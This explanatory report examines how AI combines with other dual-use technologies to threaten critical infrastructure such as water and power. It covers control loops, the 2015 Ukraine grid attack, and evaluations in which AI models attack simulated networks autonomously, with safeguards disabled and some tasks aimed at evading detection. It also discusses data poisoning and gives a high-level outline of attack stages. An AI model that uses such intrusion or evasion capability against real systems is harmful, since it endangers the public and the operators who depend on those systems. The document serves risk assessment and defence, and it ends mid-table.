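# The Convergence of AI with Other Dual-Use Technologies and the Risks to Critical Infrastructure

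## Critical infrastructure, dual-use technology and attack surfaces

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals and telephone networks, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Small industrial computers run much of the machinery in these systems, and the organisations that own these systems increasingly add networked sensors, drones, biological tools and artificial intelligence (AI). All of these technologies are useful but can do serious damage if misused. Convergence is the combination of two or more technologies to do something that none of them can do alone. The danger it adds depends on how essential services work, who might attack them and how much effort an attack takes.

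### Which systems count as critical

US law still uses the definition of critical infrastructure that Congress adopted in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers physical and virtual "systems and assets" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service, in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), traces the idea to the years between the world wars, when American and British military theorists speculated that bombers could win a war with limited effort by destroying a few vital industries. During World War II, Allied planners struggled to identify the critical targets because the Axis economies kept working around the damage.

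Officials had similar trouble after 2001. The Department of Homeland Security's database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in 2021. Partly for this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, US policy has shifted somewhat from protecting listed assets towards keeping functions going when assets fail. A European Union directive of December 2022 starts from the function. It defines infrastructure as critical if it is necessary for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The difference matters for small operators, such as a waterworks serving one town, which would be unlikely to appear on a national list of assets even though the town depends on it.

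*Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors, while the EU directive lists 11.

| Area | US sectors | EU sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and dams | Energy; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste; Dams | Energy |
| Water | Water and Wastewater | Drinking water; Waste water |
| Health | Healthcare and Public Health | Health, including the research and manufacture of medicines |
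| Food | Food and Agriculture | Production, processing and distribution of food |
| Transport | Transportation Systems | Transport |
| Finance | Financial Services | Banking; Financial market infrastructure |
| Communications and computing | Communications; Information Technology | Digital infrastructure |
| Government | Government Services and Facilities; Emergency Services | Public administration |
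| Industry and commerce | Chemical; Critical Manufacturing; Defense Industrial Base; Commercial Facilities | None |
| Space | None | Space (ground stations and similar facilities) |

The number of critical infrastructure sectors in the US has not changed lately, though there is pressure to raise it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to add AI companies, their models and their data centres to the list. A former homeland security official told Johnson that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar requests.

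Biotechnology has no sector of its own on either list. The United States covers it under other sectors, mainly health, food and agriculture, and chemicals. In *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology objects that none of these sectors is specific to biotechnology and that together they miss part of the field, including much sensitive genetic data. It still advises Congress to have biotechnology covered under the existing sectors rather than create a new one. The EU's health sector includes companies that develop or manufacture medicines, but its list has no chemicals sector, so a plant that uses microbes to make industrial chemicals would probably not be covered.

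### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology can be used for beneficial purposes or to cause serious harm. Export-control officials often use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. The broader definition fits infrastructure better, because a criminal gang or an angry former employee can shut down a water system without any military purpose.

Dual-use technologies differ from purely military ones, such as guided missiles, which are designed to destroy and have no peaceful use. A power company can fly a commercial drone along a transmission line to look for damaged equipment, but an attacker could use the same camera and flight controls to find equipment on the line and hit it.

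The term "dual-use" is best reserved for technologies whose possible harm is severe and comes from the same capability that makes them useful. Driving away from a burglary in a utility's van, or reading a neighbour's water bill out of curiosity, is ordinary misuse. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps and valves, is a clear example of a dual-use technology. It moves heavy machinery on command, whether the command comes from an operator or an intruder. Software that finds security flaws is another example, since it helps defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. Nobody can simply remove the harmful use of such technologies and keep the good one, so protection has to come from controlling access, monitoring, or limiting the damage. The boundary is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about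 where severe harm begins.

### Attack surface and risk

An imaginary water utility will help distinguish the remaining terms. It serves a town of 4,000 people and has three workers, one well, a treatment building, a pump and a storage tank on a hill. A contractor maintains the controls and logs in from another city when something breaks.

The utility's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could enter, influence or extract something from its systems. These points include the contractor's remote login, the office email accounts, the modem that links the tank to the pump house, the supplier's software updates and the padlock on the fence. Some points let an attacker influence the system without entering it. For example, anyone who can make the tank's level sensor give a false reading can change what the pump does. Others let an attacker extract information, such as the engineering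 drawings on an office laptop. Each new connection tends to enlarge the attack surface. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that wireless links expose equipment to people who are near it but cannot touch it.

A threat is a person or event that could do harm, such as a foreign hacking group, a dismissed employee or a flood. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could exploit, for example a remote login that asks only for a password. The consequence is what the town would lose, perhaps a day of running water. Risk puts these together. The European Union defines it as the potential for loss or disruption, expressed as a combination of the size of the loss and its likelihood. For a deliberate attack, a common simplification is

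*risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence*

where *P* stands for probability. Suppose that the utility faces a one-in-ten chance of a serious attempt each year, that one attempt in five would succeed, and that a successful attack would cost $500,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. If a second login check cuts the chance of success to one in fifty, the expected loss falls to $1,000. A pump that staff can run by hand would leave both probabilities alone and shrink the consequence.

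It is easy to trust the formula too much, because nobody has good figures for a small utility and attackers adapt. An attacker who finds the remote login closed may try the email accounts, so a single repair can reduce the risk by less than the formula predicts. An average also hides the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster. The formula is useful for showing which factor a given change affects. For example, a tool that makes attacks cheaper may raise the number of attempts or their success rate without making the town any more dependent on its pump.

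The example is invented, but its setting is common. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, and by August 2026 attackers had targeted some of them in at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

### How a control loop works

The utility's information technology (IT) handles information such as bills, email and payroll. Its operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The control loop is central to OT.

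In the water tank, a sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to the PLC. The PLC compares it with limits chosen by an engineer, called set points, which might be three metres and five metres. When the level falls below three metres, the PLC sends a signal to an actuator, a device that turns the signal into physical action, here the switch on the pump's motor. The pump fills the tank, and when the sensor reads five metres, the PLC turns the pump off. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds back into the next decision. In an open loop, the pump would follow fixed settings whatever the level, and in manual mode, a person would do all the switching. According to NIST, control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

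An operator monitors the process through a human-machine interface, usually a screen that shows the tank level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets the operator change the set points. Larger systems connect many sites to one control room through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A small utility may have just one screen in the pump house and a copy of the interface on the contractor's laptop.

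An attack can disrupt the control loop at any of these stages. A false sensor reading causes a working PLC to send the wrong command. An altered set point or program has the same effect even when the reading is correct. A false display hides the problem from operators or prompts them to take a harmful action. NIST also lists blocked communications, which take away the operator's view or control, and interference with the separate safety systems that should stop the process when other controls fail.

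How quickly a disruption causes harm depends on the physical system. If the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and the town draws 50 cubic metres an hour, the level drops by half a metre an hour once the pump stops. If the water starts at three metres, staff have six hours before the tank is empty. A power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so its operators have no comparable time to respond.

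Most of the practical differences between OT and IT follow from this tie to physical equipment. A pump and its controller may stay in service for a decade or more, much longer than office computers, so the controller's software was often written before anyone expected it to be connected to the internet. Early OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. Owners later adopted standard computers and networks, which gave them remote access and business data but removed much of the isolation. Security patching is also slower in OT. An office can install a patch and restart its machines overnight, but NIST advises OT owners to test patches under field conditions first, and a waterworks cannot easily stop supplying water while it patches its systems.

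OT also has different security priorities. An office may care most about keeping its data secret, but for OT, NIST generally puts data integrity and system availability ahead of secrecy, with safety above everything. Normal security practice can conflict with these priorities. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email but could be disastrous for an operator trying to stop a pump in an emergency. Some of the best protections are very simple. Many PLCs have a physical key switch, which NIST recommends leaving in the "Run" position except when an engineer is reprogramming the device.

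### AI agents and open-weight models

AI agents and open-weight models are both dual-use in the sense above. An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. A chatbot can answer a question about a pump manual, but an agent with the right access could search the manual, read the maintenance log, write a repair order and check the result before choosing its next step. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, includes agents among the systems that challenge older security assumptions, such as the assumption that decisions happen at human speed. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and close accounts. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour,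 are published. The water utility could run such a model in the pump house without sending its drawings to an outside company, but an attacker could also run it privately and train away its refusals, and the developer could not recall the copy.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

Attackers cut power remotely well before any of these models existed. On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. Experts widely described it as the first known power outage caused by a cyberattack, according to Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016). Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, and the US firm iSight Partners identified a Russian hacking group known as Sandworm. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by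 the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack in detail. It sets aside who was responsible and concentrates on the work the attack required.

The attackers emailed office staff infected Word and Excel documents, and some recipients enabled the macros inside. This gave the attackers access to the business networks more than six months before the outage. They collected passwords, moved through the networks as if they were authorised users, and found the remote connections from there to the control networks. Those connections appear to have lacked two-factor authentication.

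After gaining access, the attackers had to learn to operate three different grid management systems, one at each company. They wrote malicious firmware, the built-in software of a device, for the converters that carried commands to the substations. In at least one company, they reconfigured the backup power supply so that the outage would also hit the company's own buildings. No investigator saw the attackers prepare, but the operation ran so smoothly that SANS and E-ISAC assess with high confidence that they tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

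On the day, the attackers locked operators out of their workstations and used the control software to open the circuit breakers. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes. The usual count of at least 27 substations is almost certainly too low, because one company alone reported 30. The attackers then disabled the converters, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

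The attackers caused the blackout by operating the grid's own controls. Their malicious software gave them access and slowed the repairs, but did not itself cut the power. The operation needed skill in deception, network intrusion, firmware and electricity distribution, and someone to coordinate it. The number of people involved is unknown, but SANS and E-ISAC judged the attack consistent with a highly structured and well-resourced group. They considered its greatest strength to be the long reconnaissance and synchronised execution, rather than any of its tools.

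Despite all that work, the outage lasted several hours and affected a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users. The companies restored service by switching to manual operation. Two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still running their grids under constraints because of the damage to their control systems.

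## What convergence means and when it creates a new risk

The attackers in Ukraine reached the grid's controls through office computers, without using AI. Whether their attack counts as convergence depends on the definition, and the word had several meanings before security specialists adopted it. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) lists some of them. Journalists used it for newsrooms that served print, broadcast and internet together, and people in information technology used it for a telephone that was also a camera and a computer.

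### How the meaning changed

The current debate began with a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. It covered nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). Its contributors looked forward to direct links between brains and machines, and one passage imagined a new sense that would let a person take in a whole book at once. They counted military superiority among the benefits but were mainly interested in extending human abilities.

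The European Commission then set up its own group of 25 experts, with Nordmann as rapporteur. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". Its examples ranged from treating obesity to a Norwegian proposal for salmon waters. The definition suits research programmes, where somebody chooses the goal in advance, better than it suits accidents, since an AI model and a networked pump can do damage together without anyone planning it.

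In *Bio Plus X*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) applied the idea of convergence to arms control. They found no agreed definition and treated convergence as a spectrum, along which technologies move closer together without necessarily merging. Chemistry and biology have converged a great deal, while 3D printing and biology overlap only in particular uses, such as printing living tissue. They examined whether pairing biology with 3D printing, AI or robotics would help someone develop, produce or deliver a biological weapon.

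They saw little advantage in printing laboratory equipment, since much of it is already on sale. A drone could carry a biological agent, but preparing the agent remains difficult, and in 2019 they knew of no case of anyone dispersing a weaponised agent by drone. They judged that most would-be attackers still lacked the necessary expertise. That judgement predates today's AI models, so it doesn't show how much those models help attackers.

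The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from emerging technologies, argues in its undated page *AI Convergence* that the dual-use nature of AI can amplify that of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. It calls AI "uniquely capable" of doing so but doesn't compare it with other technologies, and a strong case could be made for the internet too. The institute also separates convergence "by technology" from convergence "by security environment" without defining either. Its nuclear examples suggest that the second may include indirect effects. For instance, better AI analysis of surveillance data could make a country doubt that its nuclear weapons still deter anyone, even if no AI system is connected to those weapons.

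*A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025), a paper commissioned by Canada's foreign ministry, classifies AI, 3D printing and quantum technologies as "enabling" because they speed up work in other fields, and synthetic biology as "generative" because it creates new biological systems. Vestergaard assesses all four by their effect on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including how they could help inspectors detect such weapons.

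The UK government's *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025) defines convergence in general terms, as the tendency of originally unrelated technologies to become "more closely integrated and even unified" as they develop. The researchers began with 46 technologies, which make 1,035 possible pairs. That was too many to review by hand, so they wrote a script to count the Google Scholar results for each pair together with the word "cyber". They then chose 11 pairs, aiming for a mix of prominent and less familiar technologies.

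The paper counts are a weak guide to danger because they measure how much academics write about a pair of technologies. A dangerous combination that nobody has studied would score zero. The literature search returned 2,083 papers on the combination of AI and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real equipment, and the researchers kept 27 of them. It returned none on the combination of swarm technology and neurotechnology. AI dominated the rankings, perhaps partly because the researchers searched for all AI-related technologies under one broad term.

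These differences determine which cases an analyst studies. Suppose criminals hijack thousands of networked appliances and cause a blackout. The UK researchers' definition would cover the case, the Future of Life Institute's would cover it only if AI played a part, and Vestergaard's paper would exclude it because no weapon of mass destruction is involved. Business writers use "convergence" differently. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) presents combining technologies as a source of commercial advantage and distinguishes "combination", "convergence" and "compounding". According to Oil Review Middle East's *WEF report highlights transformative technology convergences*, the Forum uses "combination" for joining distinct technologies and "convergence" for the restructuring of value chains that follows. Security writers use "convergence"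 to mean something closer to the Forum's "combination".

### Three roles for AI

Two analysts may agree that AI and another technology have converged but mean different things by "converged". The small water utility with its tank on a hill can illustrate the possible meanings.

An attacker may use AI against the utility's equipment, for example to look for flaws in the pump controller's software. This can happen even if the utility has no AI of its own. The utility's protection depends on ordinary security, such as a stronger check on the contractor's remote login, and on any limits the AI's developer places on misuse.

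AI may also be a component of the system. Suppose the utility installs a model that forecasts demand and sets the pump's schedule. An attacker can now make the tank run low on a hot afternoon by feeding the model bad data, without touching the controller. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means corrupting data so that a model trained on it, or a decision based on it, goes wrong. In the papers on AI and digital twins that the UK government researchers reviewed, tampering with data was the second most common area of risk, after data security, privacy and intellectual property. The utility decides how much authority to give the model. It could keep a simple float switch that starts the pump when the water is low, whatever the forecast.

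The other technology may also give AI a way to act on the physical world. A language model can open a valve through a controller or grow a microbe through a robotic laboratory, but it cannot do either on its own. The World Economic Forum reports that automated laboratories in China already link robots, AI and data platforms to speed up discovery. Brockmann and colleagues describe cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. One company's robots could perform more than 60 tasks. The services required customers to be formally affiliated with a company or university, which ruled out complete anonymity. The laboratory's owner, not the AI's developer, controls that safeguard.

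A single attack can combine these roles. An attacker's AI agent might manipulate the utility's forecasting model so that it empties the tank through the pump. Investigators would need to record each role separately, because the utility can't work out what to repair if it knows only that AI was involved.

### Integration, systemic risk and hybrid threats

Engineers often use the term "IT/OT convergence" when a company links its office networks to its control systems. The UK government researchers count this as convergence and cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010. "Integration" is a better word for the connection itself. A utility that sends its daily pumping totals to the billing office has integrated IT and OT, but if data can flow only towards the office, an outsider can't use the link to run the pump. In Ukraine, outsiders used such links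 to open circuit breakers remotely. That attack counts as convergence, even without AI, because office networks and grid controls together made possible what neither did alone.

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of a system will bring down the whole. It can arise without convergence, as when a storm causes widespread failure, and an attack that combines technologies may do no more than empty a single tank. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report funded by the Future of Life Institute, closely links the two ideas. Drawing on workshops with more than 300 participants, it concludes that AI risk emerges from interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them. This is plausible, but it describes nearly every technological risk, so it does little to distinguish new risks from old ones.

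A hybrid threat is a campaign in which an adversary, usually a state, combines methods such as hacking, sabotage and false news, mostly short of open war. The methods share a purpose but may have no technical connection. For example, if saboteurs cut a telephone cable and their colleagues then spread rumours about the outage, the campaign is hybrid even though no technologies have converged.

### A test for a new risk

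Combining AI with another technology creates a new risk if it gives attackers a way to cause harm that they would not have with only one of the two. To test this, an analyst first describes the harm precisely, including who does what and with what result. The analyst then asks whether the same attacker could cause that harm without AI, with about the same effort. If so, AI is not essential. The analyst then repeats the question with AI restored and the other technology removed. Deciding what counts as "about the same effort" takes judgement, because enough experts with enough time could do much of what AI does. But if an attack once took fifty specialists and now takes one amateur, the risk is new for practical purposes.

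This removal test gives a rough yes or no. Epidemiologists have a method for measuring the size of the effect that carries over well. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. If the two effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 1.51%. The remaining 2.99 percentage points are the interaction.

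The same sum works for expected loss, *R*. With *X* as the other technology,

*interaction = R(both) − R(AI alone) − R(X alone) + R(neither)*

Suppose *X* is internet-connected pump controls, and one region's waterworks face the following losses from attacks, in millions of dollars a year. The figures are invented.

| | Pumps not connected | Pumps connected |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 1 | 2 |
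| Attackers with AI | 1.5 | 5 |

AI alone adds $0.5 million a year to the original loss of $1 million, and connected pumps alone add $1 million. A planner who studied them separately would expect a loss of $2.5 million with both. The actual loss is $5 million, twice what the planner expected. The interaction accounts for the missing $2.5 million (5 − 1.5 − 2 + 1). It also affects what is worth fixing, because disconnecting the pumps saves $1 million a year if attackers have no AI and $3.5 million if they do. For the same reason, VanderWeele and Knol consider this additive measure the more relevant one for public health. By this measure, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

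A positive interaction does not prove that there is a new route, though. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI may affect all three. Because these factors multiply, increasing any two raises risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If AI makes attempts 1.5 times as frequent and connected pumps double each attempt's chance of success, the loss with both is 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. That is 0.5 more than the planner expected, without any new kind of attack. Only the remaining 2 suggests that AI and connected pumps together do something that neither does alone.

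The choice between adding and multiplying the two effects can reverse the answer. In the lung cancer data, multiplying them would predict a risk of about 5.8%, which is more than the 4.5% observed. The interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. Pearce and Greenland (2022) write in *On the evolution of concepts* that epidemiologists who called the excess over the sum "synergy" left the meaning of that word ambiguous. An analyst cannot tell from the number how two causes work together, so the removal test is still needed.

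Nobody can fill in the table for real infrastructure with much confidence. Epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers, but by late 2026 it would be hard to find a region whose attackers have no access to AI. The data for the top row must therefore come from earlier years, when the pumps, attackers and defences were also different. Utilities that connect their pumps may be larger or richer, which could also affect their risk. Serious attacks are rare, and attackers seldom disclose their tools. AI also helps defenders, for instance by detecting intrusions, so *R*(AI alone) could be lower than *R*(neither). The interaction could be negative if AI monitoring made connected pumps safer.

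Small errors also add up. If each of the four figures is off by 0.7, the result can be off by 2.8, which is enough to turn 2.5 into a negative number. Such an estimate is unreliable, but the formula is still useful because anyone who claims that a combination is dangerous then has to say how large the loss would be with only one of the technologies.

### Four hard cases

All four cases are scenarios, and the verdicts depend on details that headlines tend to leave out.

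**An AI-written phishing email to a utility's office** is usually not a case of convergence, though it looks like one. The attackers in Ukraine needed no AI to get in by email. A language model makes such emails cheaper to produce and more convincing, which raises the number of attempts or their success rate, but attackers still get in the same way. The UK government researchers do count AI-generated fakes combined with social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or money, as an example of convergence. But social engineering is a technique rather than a technology, and con artists used it long before computers. AI-written phishing could still easily do utilities more harm than an exotic attack that passes the test.

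An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network could use AI to add a realistic tumour to a patient's scan. Without digital imaging, there would be no file to alter. Without AI, a skilled forger might manage it, but the work would be slow because a body scan consists of many linked images and the false tumour must be consistent across all of them. The case is therefore convergent, with AI as the attacker's tool. It would not count as convergent if the harm were defined only as the patient getting the wrong treatment, since the intruder could cause that by swapping the names on two genuine scans.

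If an attacker took over a large number of internet-connected heaters and switched them on together to overload the grid, the attack would depend on convergence between networked appliances and the power system, since neither would make it possible alone. AI is not essential to this attack. The 2016 Mirai attack used a mass of poorly secured devices to disrupt Twitter and Netflix without AI, and switching heaters on at the same moment requires little more than a timer. AI would be essential only if the attack depended on something a person could not readily work out, such as when the grid is weakest from hour to hour.

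Suppose a laboratory orders custom DNA online, and malicious software on its computer changes the order before it is sent. This attack is a case of convergence because it requires both computing and biotechnology. It doesn't require AI if the intruder already knows what to substitute. If the intruder lacks that knowledge and an AI model supplies the design, AI is essential too. The laboratory's staff might be unable to tell from the order whether the attack depended on AI.

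## How AI helps attackers reach industrial control systems

An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water has to know how to break into computers and how pumps work. Few people know both, which for years helped protect industrial control systems, the part of OT that runs machinery. Whether AI creates a new risk depends largely on how much of the missing skill it can supply.

### Why obscure equipment was hard to attack

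Offices around the world run much the same operating systems and email programs, so an attacker who learns to break into one can reuse the work on thousands of others. Industrial sites use far more varied systems. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint, who said that there could be just 12 of a given system in the world and that a town might depend on one of them.

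Industrial controllers used at only a few sites are more expensive to attack per target. Suppose, for illustration, that studying a controller closely enough to attack it takes $60,000 of skilled labour. That works out to $6 per target if 10,000 sites use the controller, but $5,000 if only 12 do, and most of those 12 owners may have nothing an attacker wants.

AI makes the study faster and cheaper. Wieczorek, whose company sells security services, put it at "$3 and three minutes" with a language model, though he was not reporting a measurement. In September 2026, a job of this kind took researchers more than eight hours and over $500 in AI fees, still far less than months of a specialist's time. Harry Thomas, a founder of the OT security firm Frenos, told Alspach that attackers can now get from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system.

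Obscurity has never protected all industrial control systems. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, pointed out to Alspach that many attacks on OT need nothing new, because owners leave equipment on the open internet or protect it with weak passwords. He expects AI mainly to increase the number and pace of these ordinary attacks. AI could do this while also making rare equipment worth attacking. Obscurity also hurts defenders, who struggle to find security products for rare equipment.

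### The stages of an attack

An attack on an industrial site typically has five stages: finding a target, entering its office network, crossing to operational technology (OT), understanding the process and causing a physical effect. The attackers in Ukraine needed more than six months after entering the office networks to cause the blackout.

Attackers had automated much of the search for targets before language models existed. They scan internet addresses for devices that respond to the commands industrial controllers use. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from such devices between September and November 2025, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. The number of exposed devices keeps growing despite hacking campaigns and published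 warnings about flaws, according to *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026). AI could help an attacker sort through the scan results, for example by matching a login page to a particular waterworks. It may still be impossible to tell from outside whether a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs a town's only pump or a decorative fountain. If an exposed PLC accepts commands from anyone, an attacker can reach it without going through the office network. In August 2026, a US advisory warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at exposed PLCs (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026).

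AI models are now very good at breaking into office networks, at least in tests. The US consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a test network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee login, and it was the only model to break in without one. In a later update, Booz Allen found that Claude Opus 5 took full control on every attempt, with or without a stolen login. A cheap piece of supporting software was enough to upset the ranking, so a low score for a model tested without such software may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it. Breaking into an office network requires little knowledge of the site, and much of that knowledge is public, such as the name of the contractor an email should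 appear to come from.

How hard it is to cross from the office network to OT depends on how the site connects them. An AI model can quickly read network maps and configuration files and pick out the industrial equipment. In Monterrey, Mexico, a model identified a water utility's industrial gateway for an intruder, but the attempt to get through it failed. The attacker still has to learn which links exist at the site and which accounts they accept. Outside companies often have that information. SANS warns that engineering firms and system integrators have trusted access to many sites and detailed documentation for them, so breaking into one supplier can open a way into dozens of sites. At the small utility with its tank on a hill, the contractor's laptop could supply most of the information and access an attacker lacks. A site can also close the route from the office completely, for example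 with a link that only carries data out of OT.

Once inside OT, the attacker has to work out what the equipment does. The industrial security company Dragos found that in 2025 attackers began mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure instead of only breaking in and waiting, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. AI could make this mapping easier for less skilled groups. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* includes a warning that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, from which anyone determined enough could learn about control loops.

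Plants, however, change in ways their drawings do not show. Suppose workers at the utility added a float switch last winter that starts the pump whenever the tank runs low, and nobody updated the documents. A model given every document would wrongly predict that disabling the PLC would empty the tank. Weeks of recorded data might not correct the mistake, because the data would not show a switch that had never been triggered.

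Causing physical harm is the last stage. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but choosing one that will do damage takes engineering knowledge. Help Net Security illustrates this with two cases from the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, contained a coding error that made it delete itself. Its developers had also not finished the function meant to tamper with the water.

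The cases support a weaker conclusion than Help Net Security's, which attributes the difference between the two outcomes entirely to knowledge of the industry. ZionSiphon failed because of a bug and some missing code, and AI models are good at fixing bugs and writing code. A model might have got the software working without its developers learning anything more about water systems.

Attackers who don't understand an industrial system may still cause harm. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that these systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them.

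### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, which a model must attack on its own in many linked steps. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on OT. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. It did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

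AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, the Cooling Tower result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying.

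Repeated attempts are riskier in a real plant, though, because staff may notice. Both ranges represent small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. AISI also did not penalise the model for actions that would trigger security alerts. The result shows that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack when no one is defending the network.

AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks test skills such as finding flaws in websites and analysing unfamiliar programs, so the trend may not hold for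 tasks that require understanding a chemical plant.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. The range simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Despite its name, it does not simulate a power company's controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network had been through a security design review and that nobody had planted a way in. The earlier ranges had a planted route.

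*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

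The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect began with a foothold inside the network. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. Other conditions made the test harder or easier, and their combined effect is hard to judge. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but less to search.

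The lack of a security team at small utilities may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its network attack simulations but in only 52% of tasks that required evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in 51% of the evasion tasks, so the newer model was better at breaking into networks but barely better at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. These results would be more reassuring to a large power company with a round-the-clock security team than to a waterworks with three employees.

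Zero Energy shows that a model can take over a carefully designed office network, probably one better protected than a typical small utility's. The range had no pumps or controllers, so it provides no evidence that the models could cross from the office network to OT, understand an industrial process or damage anything.

### From attack plans to moving equipment

In October 2026, Frenos published a test of the planning needed for an industrial attack. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about potential targets and asked them to piece together the steps needed to reach specific objectives. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans, or 252 per model on average. Sabin reports the results:

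| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
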